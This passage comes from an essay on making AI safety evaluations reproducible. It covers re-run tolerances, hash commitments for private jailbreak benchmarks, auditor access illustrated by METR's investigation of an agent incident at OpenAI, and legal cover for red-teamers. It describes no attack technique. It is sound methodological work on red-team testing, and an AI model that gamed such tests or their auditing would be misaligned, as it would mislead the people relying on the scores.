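Operators should arrange a re-run soon after they publish, while the provider still offers the snapshot. Others can use the saved logs to check the grading and the arithmetic, but not whether the model would behave the same way again.

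### How close a re-run should come

A second team won't get exactly the same score, so the two teams need to agree beforehand on how large a difference they will accept. This tolerance should cover only the randomness in the answers and the grading, because a re-run uses the same prompts. The usual margin of error is unsuitable because it also allows for how the score would change with a different set of prompts.

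If item *i* produces a harmful answer with probability *p*ᵢ, and the *n* items are independent, the standard deviation of a single run's score is

√(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / n.

Suppose the model always refuses 280 of the 300 requests, always answers 6 and answers the other 14 half the time. Its average attack success rate is 13 out of 300, or 4.3%. Only those 14 requests vary between runs, so the standard deviation of a single run's score is 0.6 points. Two single runs should differ by less than about 1.7 points 95% of the time. The ordinary margin of error for a difference between two such scores is about 3.3 points, so a team that used it would accept many re-runs that had gone wrong. If each side averages five runs, the 1.7-point tolerance shrinks to about 0.8 points.

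The teams should also compare individual items. In this example, we would expect two runs to disagree on about 7 of the 300 requests. If the totals match but the runs disagree on 30, something has probably changed, and the differences happen to cancel out in the total. The original team can estimate these figures from its own repeats, though five repeats give only a rough idea of each item's probability.

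A successful re-run can't confirm a difference smaller than its tolerance. If two models' scores are half a point apart, a re-run that matches both to within 0.8 points provides little evidence about which model is safer.

Agent tests need wider tolerances or tighter control of the hardware. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that differences in the computing setup alone could change scores by more than the few percentage points that often separate leading models. A container digest does not fix the memory and processor time an agent gets, so the entry for an agent test should state those too.

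### Tests that have to stay private

Ghosh (2026) points out in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* that private methods, code and data all make an evaluation harder to scrutinise. Even if the data must stay private, the code can be public. For *Evaluating agents on the Hub*, Rogge (2026) ran six open models on a private engineering benchmark from Google, using Hugging Face's servers, and published the code.

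The owner of a private test can run it on an open model without sending the items to the developer, but testing a closed model requires passing them through the provider's servers. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic says that external evaluations of its models use settings under which it does not retain the data, though evaluators have to take this on trust.

An operator can offer four kinds of evidence about a private test, and they establish different things.

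| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash published in advance | the items have not changed since that date | whether they are any good, and whether the operator used them |
| Second evaluator | another team gets the same score from the same items | faults in the items or judge that both teams share |
| Partial release | the quality of the released items | the quality of the rest, unless an outsider chose the sample |
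| Access for auditors | whether the published account matches what the auditors saw | anything that they did not see |

The operator computes a hash of the file of test items and publishes the hash before testing any model. An auditor who later receives the file can check that its hash matches. This prevents the operator from dropping questions on which a favoured model did badly, but only if the operator published a single hash, because an operator that published hashes of ten different files could reveal whichever file suited it.

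A tree of hashes lets the operator reveal one item at a time. The operator hashes each item, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains, which it publishes. For a 300-item test, an item and at most nine hashes are enough to prove that the item belonged to the original set. The operator should add a random string to each item before hashing it. Otherwise, someone who guessed a question could hash the guess and find out whether it was right.

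This makes partial release much more informative, because an auditor can choose items at random and the operator can't substitute better ones. If 30 of the 300 items are faulty, a random sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one. If only 3 are faulty, the chance falls to 27%, so a sample this size can detect a badly made test but will probably miss a few isolated mistakes. For dangerous items, a qualified auditor would see the sample and the public would see only the verdict.

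A second evaluator gives the strongest evidence for the score itself. For a tracker such as Gray Swan's, a practical combination would be to publish a single hash before testing, have an expert read a random sample, and have another organisation re-run the test on a few of the models. Gray Swan could do all of this without publishing any attacks.

### What access can establish

Access for auditors is the only one of the four that covers a company's evidence beyond the test. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results useful now that leading AI companies have promised outside evaluators access to their operations. The distinction in the title is sound, and METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident illustrates it. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two of its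 staff and a contractor worked at OpenAI for six days in total. OpenAI set the range of dates they could examine, and its own investigation of the incident was outside their scope.

METR's work was originally planned for two days, but OpenAI invited the team back in early August to clear up questions about how OpenAI had put the datasets together, and again in mid-August after METR noted that the data was incomplete. On the last visit, OpenAI provided a fuller set of transcripts, which METR believes greatly strengthened its report. Had the work ended after two days, METR's evidence would have been much weaker, even though its access was genuine.

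The same case supports a reply to the sceptics, since METR could identify the gaps only because it was there. Access agreements could make such gaps easier to find. A company could give the evaluator a list of every run in the period, with a hash of each log, and let the evaluator choose which logs to read. Missing transcripts would then show up as missing entries. The evaluator would still depend on the company to make the list complete.

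METR also published the terms of its access, including a statement that the report notes every redaction by OpenAI that was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free API credits. Another team would need a similar invitation and budget to check METR's experiments.

*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes a larger change, in which third-party auditors take over measurement from the companies. It exaggerates when it says that every other high-stakes industry has solved the problem this way. Drug companies run most of their own clinical trials and American carmakers certify their own cars, but regulators can inspect the trial data and test the cars. AI developers face much less outside checking of this kind. Third-party measurement would remove one conflict of interest, but an auditor's score would need the same logs and re-runs as anyone else's.

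Outsiders who re-run a safety leaderboard without an invitation also risk having their accounts closed, because a re-run can mean sending a provider hundreds of harmful requests, which may look like abuse. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, warn that independent evaluation of AI lacks legal protection and that many researchers do not report the flaws they find. They offer wording that developers could adopt to protect good-faith research. Leaderboard operators could ask each provider for written permission that covers both their own tests and later re-runs.
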